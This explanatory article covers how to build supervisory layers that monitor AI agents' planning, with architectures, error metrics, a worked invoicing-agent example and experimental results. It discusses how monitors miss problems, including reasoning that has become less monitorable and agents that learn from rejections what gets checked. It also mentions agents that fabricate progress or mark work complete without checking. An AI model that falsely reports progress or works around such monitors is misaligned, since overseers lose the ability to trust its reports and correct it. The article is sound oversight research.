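# Supervisory layers that monitor an AI agent's planning: how to build them, when they should intervene, and what the evidence shows

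## What a supervisory layer watches, and the terms needed to describe it

A supervisory layer is a component of an AI agent that observes how the agent plans and reasons, and can remind, redirect or stop it. It consists of a monitor, a rule for when to intervene, and a set of interventions. An agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps, choosing each step itself. It searches, edits files, runs code and reads the results. An agent can fail in ways that are visible only across several steps. For example, it can try the same broken fix ten times, and each attempt will look sensible on its own.

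Plan monitoring predates language models by decades. According to *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014), the STRIPS robot system of 1972 had an execution monitor, PLANEX, that recognised plan failures and replanned to recover from them. Plans in such systems were lists of formal operations, so a program could check the conditions of each one. A language-model agent mostly plans in prose, so its supervisor first has to work out what the plan is.

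### The agent cycle

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle that many language-model agents follow. The model receives an observation from its environment and responds with an action, such as a search query, or with a thought, which is a piece of free text. It chooses each move based on the context so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). *ReAct* added thoughts by enlarging the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought does not change the environment or bring back an observation. It only adds to the context on which later choices depend. This helps a supervisor because a bad thought leaves nothing to undo, whereas a bad action may already have deleted a file.

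Commercial agents run on much the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program assembles a prompt from instructions, tool definitions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

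The prompt therefore keeps growing, and when it nears the model's limit, the program replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its agent toolkit that this version may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. The model can then lose a constraint that the user stated only once, at the start. A supervisory layer that keeps its own copy of the task still has that constraint.

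A trajectory is the full record of a run. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, write it as τ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), where each a is a model call, tool call or control action and each o is what came back. The supervisory layer works from this record, though parts of it may be unreadable. According to Bolin, Codex receives the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a monitor built outside the model provider may have to work from the summary.

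Upreti and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit planning. In implicit planning, the model decides the next step as it goes, or makes and executes a plan within one response. In explicit planning, the agent formalises a multi-step plan, executes it and possibly refines it. Codex has a tool for explicit planning, `update_plan`, which takes a plan and an optional explanation. A monitor can compare successive versions of such a plan line by line, but it cannot assume that the agent will follow the plan.

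Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 trajectories of a programming agent in *From Plan to Action*, using four models and eight variations of the plan, to see how far agents comply with the plans they receive. Without an explicit plan, the agents fell back on workflows from their training, which were often incomplete. A standard plan raised the share of software issues they resolved, and periodic reminders of the plan could reduce violations. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, so a supervisor that enforces plans without judging their quality could do harm.

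*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measures adherence as the fraction of still-needed plan units that the agent completes within its budget. Counting only still-needed units avoids penalizing an agent for skipping an obsolete step. However, a low score can result as easily from a tight budget or an overlong plan as from an agent departing from its plan. A supervisor does better to track both the declared plan and the plan that the agent's actions imply.

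### Object level and meta level

The terms for the relation between an agent and its supervisor come from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognitive processes into an object level and a meta level. In an AI agent, the object level plans, reasons and acts on the task. The meta level observes the object level, which is called monitoring, and can change what it does, which is called control. Control can start, continue or end an action.

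They also require the meta level to contain a model of the object level. In a supervisory layer, that model can be as simple as a count of repeated commands or as detailed as a second language model's running account of what the agent is trying to do.

A system can have either monitoring or control without the other, because sending instructions to an agent doesn't reveal what it is doing. Reminders sent every fixed number of steps, whatever the agent is doing, are control without monitoring. Results from Liu, Dehghan and colleagues suggest that even these can help. Nelson and Narens use the term "spylike" for a mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, such as a dashboard that only logs an agent's errors for later review. Upreti and colleagues argue that current language models are similar in one respect, because they can carry signals about their own reliability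 and still fail to use them when choosing actions.

A system with both flows can still fail. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but on the later test they recalled 49%. Control worked as intended, since participants stopped studying when they judged that they were ready, but that judgement was wrong.

The 1990 framework assumes that the object level has no model of the meta level, which transfers badly to AI agents. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) restates this assumption for language models, with only the meta level having a model of the other level. In Anthropic's toolkit, when a hook (a function that runs outside the model's context at fixed points in the cycle) rejects a tool call, the model receives the rejection message and typically tries something else. The agent can thus learn from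 its own context that something is checking its actions, and roughly what gets rejected. That knowledge alone may change how it behaves after an intervention.

Much of the literature calls all this metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no clear definition of the term for language models. Many researchers use it for any round of reflection and revision. The terms "monitoring" and "control" are plainer and don't imply a view about machine minds.

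### Planning stability

The monitor should look for a loss of planning stability. As a working definition, an agent has planning stability when its plans keep advancing its objectives without looping, being constantly rewritten, or switching back and forth between goals. This definition is useful because a monitor can look for evidence of each failure in a trajectory.

Loops and plan churn are the most visible problems. A loop is a repeated sequence of states and actions, or of arguments, that adds no progress. Plan churn is frequent rewriting of a plan without new information. A stall is any stretch without progress, whether or not the steps repeat. Yao and colleagues labelled failed runs by hand on questions that need several Wikipedia lookups, and attributed 47% of the failures to reasoning errors, a category that includes getting stuck in repeated thoughts and actions. The figure was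 16% for a model that reasoned without taking actions. The samples were small and the model dates from 2022, so the percentages should carry little weight now.

Objective conflict occurs when pursuing one goal or instruction prevents or undoes another. It can show up as edits that cancel earlier edits, or as a plan item that the user's instructions rule out.

Reasoning depth is the amount of computation an agent uses to deliberate before it acts or answers. Anthropic's toolkit has an effort setting that trades time and cost against depth within each response. A monitor can count the words in an agent's reasoning with one line of code, but to judge whether the count is too high or too low, it has to estimate how hard the problem is. One usable sign of a mismatch, from Upreti and colleagues, is that trajectories run to the same length on easy and hard queries.

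Two older meanings of "stability" are easy to confuse with this one. One is "plan stability", which planning researchers use for how little a new plan differs from the one it replaces, a usage that goes back to *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006). In one of their sets of experiments, repairing the old plan changed 8.9% of its first-step actions, while planning from scratch changed 66.0%, according to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026). *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) applies the same idea to travel agents and measures the share of commitments, such as a hotel booking for a city, that survive a revision.

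These distances measure how much two plans differ, not whether the change was justified. An agent stuck in a loop may preserve its plan perfectly, while one that replaces its itinerary because the airline cancelled the flight scores badly even though it was right to replan. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* partly addresses this by putting feasibility first, so that keeping old commitments never excuses an invalid itinerary. A monitor can still use the distance as evidence of churn, provided it also checks whether the agent received new information before the rewrite.

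In control theory, an equilibrium is stable if the system stays near it after a small disturbance, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. Engineers can prove stability because they have state variables, a measure of distance and equations for how the state changes. None of control theory's guarantees carry over to planning stability, because an agent whose state is a long text has no agreed version of any of these. An agent also has to finish a job, whereas a thermostat has to hold a setting. An agent that returns to the same failing edit after every interruption might count as stable under the control-theory definition.

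### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor raises an alarm when it detects something wrong, and it can err in two directions. A false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded if left alone. A missed detection is silence on a run that goes on to fail. Suppose a monitor observes 200 runs without ever intervening (the counts are invented):

| | Run fails | Run succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
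| Alarm | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| No alarm | 10 | 128 | 138 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The monitor catches 30 of the 40 failures (75%) and raises an alarm on 32 of the 160 good runs (20%). Because 32 of its 62 alarms are false, a layer that acted on every alarm would interfere with good runs more often than with failing ones. False alarms outnumber correct ones because the base rate of failure is low, with only 40 of the 200 runs failing. At the same two rates, about four in five alarms would be justified if the agent failed half the time.

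By this definition of a false alarm, an alarm that correctly detects a loop still counts as false if the agent would have got out of the loop by itself (self-recovery). The definition also means that nobody can fill in the table while the layer is intervening, because an intervention hides what the run would have done. Measuring a monitor therefore requires the spylike arrangement, in which the layer watches without intervening, even though that arrangement is useless as supervision.

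Most monitors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms. The usual summary across all thresholds is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

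Treating the table as a yes-or-no score gives 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one failing and one succeeding run. The monitor raises an alarm only on the failing run in 3,840 pairs and treats both runs alike in 2,240. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (3,840 + 1,120) / 6,400 = 0.775. It stays at 0.775 when the agent fails half the time, so a builder cannot use it to predict how many alarms will be false. Unless the evaluator builds timing into the cases, an alarm at the last step counts as much as one at the tenth.

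AUROC measures the power to separate right from wrong, which Liu, Gani and colleagues call sensitivity. It does not measure calibration, the match between a stated probability and the actual frequency. A monitor that gives every failing run a 0.9 chance of failure and every good run 0.8 has a perfect AUROC but is badly calibrated, because none of the runs it rated 0.8 failed.

### A coding agent with 60 steps

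Anthropic's documentation describes an agent that fixes failing tests in four turns. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports that all three pass. The run below is invented and goes less smoothly.

A coding agent has 60 steps to make one failing test pass in a small invoicing library. Each step consists of some reasoning, one tool call and its result. The agent must not change the library's public interface, which is the set of functions, arguments and return values that other programs rely on, including the function `total()`. Up to step 23, the agent writes about 200 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per step.

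| Steps | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs all 48 tests | 47 pass; the invoice test expects 41.30 and gets 41.29 |
| 2–4 | Reads `invoice.py`, the test file and a helper file, `money.py` | The contents of each file |
| 5 | Records a plan: find the rounding fault, fix it inside `total()`, run all tests | Plan stored |
| 6–7 | Edits `total()` to round each line before adding; runs the test | Fails with 41.31 |
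| 8–9 | Edits `total()` to round once, after adding; runs the test | Fails with 41.29 |
| 10–21 | Makes these two edits in turn, three more times each, with new comments and variable names; runs the test after every edit | 41.31 and 41.29, alternating |
| 22 | Writes that `total()` could take an extra argument, `rounding`; searches for code that calls `total()` | 14 calls, in three other packages |
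| 23 | Changes the second item of the plan to "add a `rounding` argument to `total()`" | Plan stored |
| 24 | Reasons for 6,000 tokens about whether an optional argument changes the public interface; reopens `money.py` | Same contents as at step 4 |
| 25 | Reasons for 9,000 tokens about the argument and about three rounding conventions; reopens the test file | Same contents as at step 3 |
| 26 | Reasons for 11,000 tokens about the argument and the conventions; reopens `invoice.py` | The file as the edit at step 20 left it |

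At this point the test still fails, `total()` takes the same arguments as before, and 34 steps remain.

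## Choosing where the supervisory layer sits

The invoicing agent began repeating itself at step 10 and was still stuck at step 26. A supervisory layer's position determines how soon it could have detected this and what it could have done about it. A layer inside each step can act before the next tool call. An outside manager can act when it next reviews progress, and a layer that relies on user complaints can act only after the run has ended. Most of these positions have precedents in robots and symbolic AI systems that predate language-model agents.

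### Layers separated by speed

In the mid-1980s, most robot control systems sensed the world, made a plan and then executed it, with information flowing only in that direction. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this design. The world could change while the planner was still working, and when one step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried on with the remaining steps in circumstances they did not fit.

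At least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at a similar solution in which three components run as separate processes. The controller links sensors directly to motors and stores almost nothing. The sequencer chooses which of the controller's behaviours to run, such as following a wall, and stores a record of what has happened. The deliberator does slow computation such as planning, which involves predicting the future. A robot may switch behaviours several times before the deliberator returns an answer.

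Supervision in this design starts in the lowest layer, the controller. Gat wants controller algorithms that detect any failure to do their job, since algorithms that never fail are impossible on real robots. The sequencer or the deliberator then corrects the failure. This lets the upper layers respond quickly, but only to failures that the controller recognises. Gat describes one that a simple controller would miss. When a robot following a smooth wall turns too far towards it, the sonar pulse bounces away and the wall suddenly seems distant, so the robot keeps turning towards it. Gat's robot Alfred dealt with this by rejecting any reading much greater than the last known distance, and by stopping after two metres without a valid reading.

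In a 1993 robot contest, Alfred came second in escaping from a furnished office and was the only robot to complete the other event, finding a coffeepot in a maze and delivering it. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days. The contest shows that the design can work with simple parts, but the results don't show how much the layers contributed compared with the maze map or the wall-following code.

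Two of Alfred's rules carry over to language-model agents. The first was that the robot slowed as soon as it detected an obstacle, but sped up again only after several clear readings in a row. A supervisor could likewise restrict an agent after one alarm and lift the restriction only after several good steps. The second was to handle collisions in the controller. Gat would have preferred to use the sequencer, but a collision strained the drive mechanism and the robot had to back up quickly. For the same reason, a check on irreversible commands such as file deletion belongs directly in front of the tool call, even if a slower component reviews the whole plan later.

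### Supervision when the agent cannot choose

Soar, a symbolic AI architecture, builds supervision into the process of selecting its next step. It proposes candidate steps, called operators, and selects among them by preference. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists four ways selection can fail: a tie, a conflict, a rejection or a missing choice. Soar represents each failure as a typed impasse and creates a substate with its own decision process to resolve the impasse. The substate then returns the result to the parent state.

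Soar also learns from the interruption through chunking, which turns the work done in the substate into a new rule. *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, a paper on Soar agents that learn from instructions, explains that when a similar situation arises, the rule produces the result directly and the agent avoids the impasse. Few language-model supervisors have an equivalent, so they may repeat the same diagnosis many times.

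The substate can use the agent's own data structures, and it starts work as soon as the choice fails, before the agent acts. However, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that all contact with the environment passes through Soar's top state, so a substate affects the environment only through what it returns.

In the invoicing run, a Soar agent with two candidate edits and no preference between them would have reached a tie impasse. A language model in the same position writes one of the edits, because it always produces some continuation. A builder can imitate an impasse by sampling several candidate actions and treating disagreement among them as a tie, but this requires extra model calls. Neither Soar's impasse nor this imitation catches a confident mistake, because an agent that strongly prefers a bad step never reaches an impasse.

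### Checking what happened against what should have happened

The Metacognitive Loop can catch confident mistakes because it compares outcomes with expectations. Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, divide it into three stages, in which the system notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response into place. They define an anomaly as a deviation from expected values or outcomes. In one of their examples, a robot vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge kept trying to drive through a fence that its sensors did not detect. Checking for expected forward progress would have revealed that something was wrong. The vehicle could then have responded without a diagnosis by asking for help, trying something at random or giving up.

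In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) tested the simplest version they could think of. Their object level was a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. It moved around an 8 × 8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, they abruptly changed the rewards. The meta level had one rule, which was to discard everything learned and start again if the expected reward failed to arrive three times in a row. They tried 22 changes and ran each one 20 times, with and without the rule.

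To compare the changes, they estimated the size of each as

Dₚ = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

T is the number of squares where the best direction changes, V⁺ is the number of rewards that turn from negative to positive, and V⁻ is the number that turn from positive to negative. Swapping rewards of 10 and −10 changes the best direction in all 64 squares and gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Swapping 19 and 21 gives 0.

The ordinary learner did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between the size of the change and later performance. The advantage of the learner with the rule grew with the size of the change (correlation 0.79). After the smallest changes, the learner with the rule did slightly worse than the ordinary learner because it had discarded a policy that was still nearly right. A layer whose only intervention is drastic should therefore not intervene when problems are small.

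The rule could also take a long time to respond when a good reward turned bad, because it waited for a third disappointment and the learner visited the reward no more than twice after the change, except by chance. A supervisor that counts a language-model agent's failed tests can have the same problem, because it stops receiving evidence if the agent stops running a test that keeps failing.

Anderson and colleagues give a condition for when such a layer improves performance, leaving aside what it costs to run:

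D × V > F × I

D is the number of correct detections, V the average value of intervening on one, F the number of false detections and I the average loss from an unnecessary intervention. In the invented table of 200 runs, with 30 correct detections and 32 false ones, V would have to exceed I by about 7%. I is high for a restart from scratch but may be low for a short reminder.

Later work tried to make the loop general. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* adds three ontologies (structured vocabularies for classifying anomalies and choosing responses) and applies them to a simulated autonomous vehicle. *The Metacognitive Loop* describes a general anomaly processor that engineers can add to existing AI systems, and bases its claim of greater robustness on experience and several pilot studies.

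The Metacognitive, Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA) gives the meta level a full cycle of its own. The object-level cycle deals with the world, and the meta-level cycle deals with a trace of the object level's reasoning. A later formalisation writes this trace as an alternating sequence of mental states and mental actions, (s₀, α₁, s₁, …, αₙ, sₙ). The meta level can then check the reasoning against expectations. For example, if the current state contains a goal and the agent runs its planner, the next state should contain a plan. If it doesn't, the meta level can change the reasoning method, change the goals or acquire new knowledge before the agent acts.

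This lets MIDCA monitor more than a layer that watches only outcomes can, but it needs a trace that divides cleanly into states and operations. A language model's reasoning is continuous prose, so a builder would first have to divide it into those units. The evidence for the meta level is also thin. *MIDCA* (Cox, Alavi and colleagues, 2016) reports empirical results for the object-level cycle but only "early results" for the meta-level one. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) still found very little work on controlling how an AI system uses its resources, as opposed to correcting its outputs.

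### An orchestrator that counts stalls

*Magentic-One* (2024) describes a team of language-model agents in which the supervisory layer is also the manager. An agent called the Orchestrator directs four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator keeps two records. The task ledger holds known facts, facts to look up or derive, educated guesses and the plan. The progress ledger holds the Orchestrator's answers to five questions, which it asks on every turn:

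- whether the request is complete
- whether the team is looping or repeating itself
- whether the team is making progress
- which agent should act next
- what instruction that agent should receive

The Orchestrator adds one to a counter whenever it detects a loop or a lack of progress. In the experiments, the team could continue until the count exceeded two. The Orchestrator then intervened by leaving the inner cycle, reviewing what had gone wrong and what it had learned, updating the task ledger and revising the plan. After that, all the agents cleared their contexts and started again.

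If such an orchestrator had reviewed the invoicing run after every step and recognised the repetition from step 10 onwards, the count would have reached three at step 12, cutting nine steps from the loop. But the agent gave each repeated edit new comments and variable names, so an orchestrator could easily mistake the repeats for fresh attempts. The restart is also risky. If the task ledger doesn't record that both edits failed and that the public interface must stay the same, the agent begins again without that information.

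The evidence that this supervision helps comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its contribution. *Magentic-One* replaced the Orchestrator with a version that only chose the next agent. Performance on validation questions from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, fell by 31%. Removing a single worker agent reduced it by 21% to 39%, so the full Orchestrator mattered about as much as a worker. However, the replacement lacked planning, both ledgers, progress tracking, loop detection and explicit instructions. Any of these could account for most of the 31%, and the stall counter may account for very little.

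The error analysis gives more reason for doubt. GPT-4o labelled the causes of errors in the logs, most often finding that agents repeated unproductive actions without changing strategy, which the counter should catch. The next most common cause was marking work complete without enough checking. This relates to the first question on the progress ledger, which the Orchestrator answers by reading a conversation. The ranking may not hold for current systems, since the models date from 2024 and a language model assigned the labels. Any supervisor that judges progress from the agents' own accounts can still make both errors.

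*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a group of agents for mathematical research that keeps a stricter ledger. Each entry has an identifier, a task, an owner and a status. Automated tools check that every pending item has an owner and every blocked item is traceable. The aim is partly to stop agents from using vague language to fabricate progress. Fixed fields make a missing owner easy to detect, but a false "done" status can still pass unless something tests the result.

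An orchestrator can change the plan, the instructions and which agent acts, but it is slow and expensive. Magentic-One needed dozens of model calls for most problems, which could cost several US dollars and take tens of minutes per task. The system did better relative to its best competitors on hard tasks than on easy ones, and *Magentic-One* suggests that the fixed overhead is worthwhile on long tasks but adds chances for error on short ones. A full orchestrator is probably too much for a four-turn bug fix.

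### A cheap check in every step

A language-model critic that reviews every step can intervene earlier than a stall counter, but it adds a model call each time. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DS-MCM, a system for deep search agents, which answer difficult questions by searching repeatedly and combining what they find. DS-MCM reduces the number of critic calls by first running a statistical check that takes little compute. Both the statistical check and the critic run after the agent reasons and before it chooses its next action.

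The fast check compares how uncertain the agent is with how mixed the evidence is. It groups the retrieved documents by meaning and computes their searching entropy, SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the evidence in group i. If all the documents agree, SE is 0. It also computes reasoning entropy, RE, which is the model's average uncertainty in choosing each token as it reasons. Neither number is very useful alone, because an agent should be uncertain when its sources conflict.

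Sun and colleagues therefore fit a line to steps from past successful runs, so that the expected reasoning entropy is a × SE + b. The check raises an alarm when the actual value differs from the expected one by more than kσ, where σ is the standard deviation of such differences in successful runs and k is 2. For example, with invented values of a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and σ = 0.15, the threshold is 0.3. Suppose an agent has a reasoning entropy of 1.0. If its five documents all agree, the expected value is 0.4, and the difference of 0.6 raises an alarm. If all five disagree with one another, SE is log 5, about 1.61, and the expected value is about 1.2, so the difference is only 0.2 and the agent continues. With the same conflicting documents, a reasoning entropy of 0.4 would raise an alarm for overconfidence.

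An alarm starts the slow monitor, a language model that reviews the step alongside similar steps from earlier runs, two from successful runs and two from failed ones. If it finds an error, it adds a suggestion to the agent's context. The similar steps come from a memory built from 500 earlier trajectories. Each step in the memory is labeled with the outcome of its whole run, so a sensible step in a failed run counts as a failure.

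DS-MCM raised average accuracy over four benchmarks for all three agents that Sun and colleagues tested:

| Agent | Unsupervised | With a critic at every step | With DS-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| MiroThinker | 44.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.2% | 34.8% | 41.1% |

DS-MCM added 3–7% to running time, compared with 12–22% when the critic ran at every step. Two of the benchmarks used only 100 questions each, so one question is worth one percentage point. On one of them, the English-language BrowseComp-Plus, DS-MCM raised Tongyi-DeepResearch's accuracy from 51% to 62%. Accuracy reached only 53% without the memory of past runs and 57% without searching entropy, so most of the gain depended on giving the critic relevant past cases. Accuracy also fell when the threshold was so low that the critic ran very often.

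The slow monitor is much weaker at locating the error in a failed run. Sun and colleagues tested it on Who&When, a collection of failed runs with labelled errors. On the part derived from Magentic-One, GPT-5 identified the exact faulty step in 19% of cases without the memory and 29% with it. An intervention that depends on rewinding to that step would therefore usually rewind to the wrong one.

The slow check runs only if the fast one triggers it, so an error that the fast check misses can go unreviewed. If every retrieved document repeats the same mistake and the agent confidently accepts it, both entropies are low, as they should be in a good step, and the critic doesn't run. The fast check is also designed for an agent that retrieves documents. A coding agent would need another measure of how clear its evidence is, perhaps the agreement among test results.

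False alarms from a quick first check can be tolerable, but only if the second stage can leave the output unchanged. Shakarian describes a system in which error cues (quick signs that an output may be wrong) prompt a stronger language model to make corrections. The cues had a precision of only 0.488, so slightly more than half of them were false alarms, yet the system reached an accuracy of 0.877. Shakarian also warns that accurate detection does not guarantee better results, because the correction may be no better than the original output.

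### A model of the agent's own process

SAMI, a social agent at Georgia Tech, reads students' introductory posts in an online master's programme, extracts details such as hobbies and locations, and suggests classmates to meet. It uses ChatGPT to extract these details, and ChatGPT sometimes invents, misses or misreads one. To repair these errors, Kim, Islam and Goel (2026), in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, added a meta level that consults an explicit description of how SAMI works.

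The description is a Task–Method–Knowledge model, which lists the agent's goals, how it achieves each one and what information it uses. When a student writes "I don't live in New York", the meta level compares the complaint with the task descriptions and selects the closest match, in this case extracting details from posts. If no task matches closely enough, it stops and reports that it found no relevant task. Otherwise it retrieves the student's data, classifies the error, looks up a repair function for that task, corrects the stored record and explains the change to the student.

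Kim and colleagues tested this on 20 cases built from real student data, with errors inserted where needed. Fifteen cases succeeded completely. The meta level identified the correct task and error type in 75% of cases, made the intended revision in 90% and explained it correctly in all 20. The test feedback was deliberately brief, but in a preliminary analysis with more detailed feedback, all 20 cases succeeded. The trial was small, and it measured repair after someone had found the error.

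The last condition limits the design most, because the meta level runs only when a user complains, and an error that no user notices stays in the database. But the meta level raises no false alarms of its own, and its changes are narrow and easy to check. Someone also has to keep the model of the agent up to date, as Kim and colleagues did over successive deployments. This is practical for an agent with a fixed sequence of steps, such as SAMI. A coding agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a builder could describe its tools and permissions in advance but not its plan.

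### Comparing the positions

| Design | What the layer reads | What it can change | When it can detect trouble | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer robot | Failure signals and a record of events | Which behaviour runs, and its settings | Almost at once | The controller does not recognise its own failure |
| Soar impasse | Candidate steps and preferences | The choice of next step | When the choice fails | A confident wrong choice causes no impasse |
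| Metacognitive Loop | Expected and actual outcomes | Anything from one setting to the whole policy | After a set number of missed expectations | It overreacts to small changes |
| MIDCA | A structured trace of reasoning | Reasoning method, goals, knowledge | After a faulty reasoning operation | The trace lacks clear units |
| Magentic-One | Conversation and ledgers | Plan, instructions, choice of agent | After three stalled turns | It mistakes activity for progress |
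| DS-MCM | Documents, token probabilities, reasoning, past cases | The next step, through a suggestion | Within the step | Agent and sources share an error |
| SAMI | A complaint, stored data, a model of the agent | Stored knowledge | When a user complains | Nobody complains |

A builder can combine several of these positions. For a coding agent, it is reasonable to use a fixed check before irreversible commands, a lightweight test of progress after every step, and a slower critic that runs only after an alarm. The best evidence for running the critic only after an alarm comes from DS-MCM, which Sun and colleagues compared directly with a critic that ran all the time. An orchestrator makes most sense when the task already needs several agents, since something has to assign the work anyway.

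### Actions, written reasoning and internal activations

The position of a layer also limits what it can read. Actions and their results are the easiest to obtain, because the program around the agent executes the tool calls and can log each one, and the agent cannot leave a command out of that log. In the invoicing run, the results from step 7 to step 21 alternate between 41.31 and 41.29, so a monitor could find the loop without reading any reasoning. Actions reveal much less about intentions; judged by actions alone, steps 24 to 26 look like three harmless file reads.

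Written reasoning can reveal a problem before the agent acts. At step 22 the agent wrote that `total()` could take an extra argument, a change that may break the rule about the public interface. The agent had not yet changed the function, so a monitor that read this reasoning could have reminded it of the rule in time. A monitor limited to actions would have seen only a search, then a changed plan at step 23.

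The reasoning text may be incomplete or, as with Codex, partly encrypted. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning that observers can learn less from it about what the model is doing. A layer that reads this text would probably miss more problems as a result. These misses would be hard to notice, because the reasoning can look the same whether the agent has no problem or has one and does not write it down.

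A builder who changes models should therefore remeasure a text-reading monitor's error rates, with the layer observing but not intervening, before relying on it. A high-stakes action should never be approved just because the monitor (or anyone else) found no suspicious reasoning. Changing models affects some designs more than others. A stall counter based on test results would keep working, while DS-MCM would need a new calibration line, and its slow critic would have less text to evaluate.

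A supervisor can monitor a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, even when the model doesn't write its thoughts down. A probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers, can turn them into a score at every step. This requires labelled examples from the same model and access to its internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. The score also comes without a reason that the supervisor could pass on to the agent. Shakarian cites recent work that uses activations to identify perceptual errors quickly and then starts a slower reasoning process. This supports using activations as a quick first check, but misidentifying an object is a different failure from pursuing a bad plan.

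DS-MCM uses token probabilities, which require more access than plain text but less than activations. Most builders are safest basing the supervisory layer on actions and results. Reasoning text adds early warning where it is available, and activations are worth the effort mainly for people who run the model themselves.

### Who monitors the monitor

A supervisory layer can make mistakes, so it seems to need a supervisor too, which would need another. Soar has a version of this regress, since a substate can reach an impasse and create another substate. *NL2GenSym* (2025), a paper on generating Soar rules with language models, notes that this nesting can in theory continue indefinitely. Stacking language models has the same problem, and a second model may also misread a trajectory in the same way as the first.

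An extra monitor can still be useful if it looks at something different. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents Magentic-One as a graph to detect anomalies, with the Orchestrator as the central hub and the shared ledger as a memory node. A monitor at that level can watch the Orchestrator as well as the workers. But something then has to judge the graph monitor's alarms, so the regress continues one level up.

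A fixed rule based on a clock or a counter needs no supervisor during the run, because it does not interpret the agent's plan and so the agent's reasoning cannot win it another attempt. The robot Alfred had a collision rule that ran all the time, whatever the sequencer was doing. When Alfred was trying to leave the office, it headed for one possible door and moved on to the next if a time limit expired. Magentic-One limits attempts or total time, and when it reaches a limit, the Orchestrator reports an answer or its best guess.

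The limits have to cover the supervisor as well as the agent. Suppose an agent may take at most B steps before the supervisor must intervene or end the run, and the supervisor may intervene at most R times. The run then lasts at most (R + 1) × B steps, which is 60 when B is 15 and R is 3. If every new plan resets the step count and nothing limits the number of plans, the supervisor can keep a hopeless run going forever. The supervisor's model calls need a limit too, since they cost money without using any of the agent's steps.

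These rules should run in the surrounding program, where neither the agent nor the monitor can edit them. They guarantee only that the run ends. A limit of 60 steps would stop the invoicing agent with its test still failing, but would also stop a slow run about to succeed at step 61. Builders can choose a better limit based on how long successful runs take, and people can review the runs that were cut off and adjust the limit between deployments.

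## Choosing who monitors: the agent itself or a separate component

Using the agent as its own monitor would require the fewest extra resources, because it already has the task, the plan and every tool result in its context. A builder could ask it to rate each step and trigger an intervention when the rating drops. This works only if the rating drops when the agent makes an error (monitoring) and a low rating leads to better behaviour (control). Two experiments from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about which requirement fails, mainly because they measured different things.

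### Stated confidence at the moment of an error

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested monitoring and control separately. Four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters) made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After each step, the model had to state, as percentages, its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was correct (the on-track rating).

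Theron kept only the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that an error did not simply mean the problem was too hard for the model. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each remaining attempt with a reference solution to find the first wrong step, without seeing how often the model had solved the problem. It found errors in 2,017 attempts. On 100 other faulty solutions, in which people had marked the error, it picked the right step in 85.

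The ratings barely moved when the models went wrong. At the first wrong step, the average on-track rating was 95.1% for Qwen, 97.2% for Llama, 99.2% for Mistral and 99.9% for Phi-4. Llama's rating fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of its errors, while the other models' ratings fell that far at no more than 1.6% of theirs. Llama's rating also fell that far at 4.1% of comparable correct steps, so even a drop that large was weak evidence of an error.

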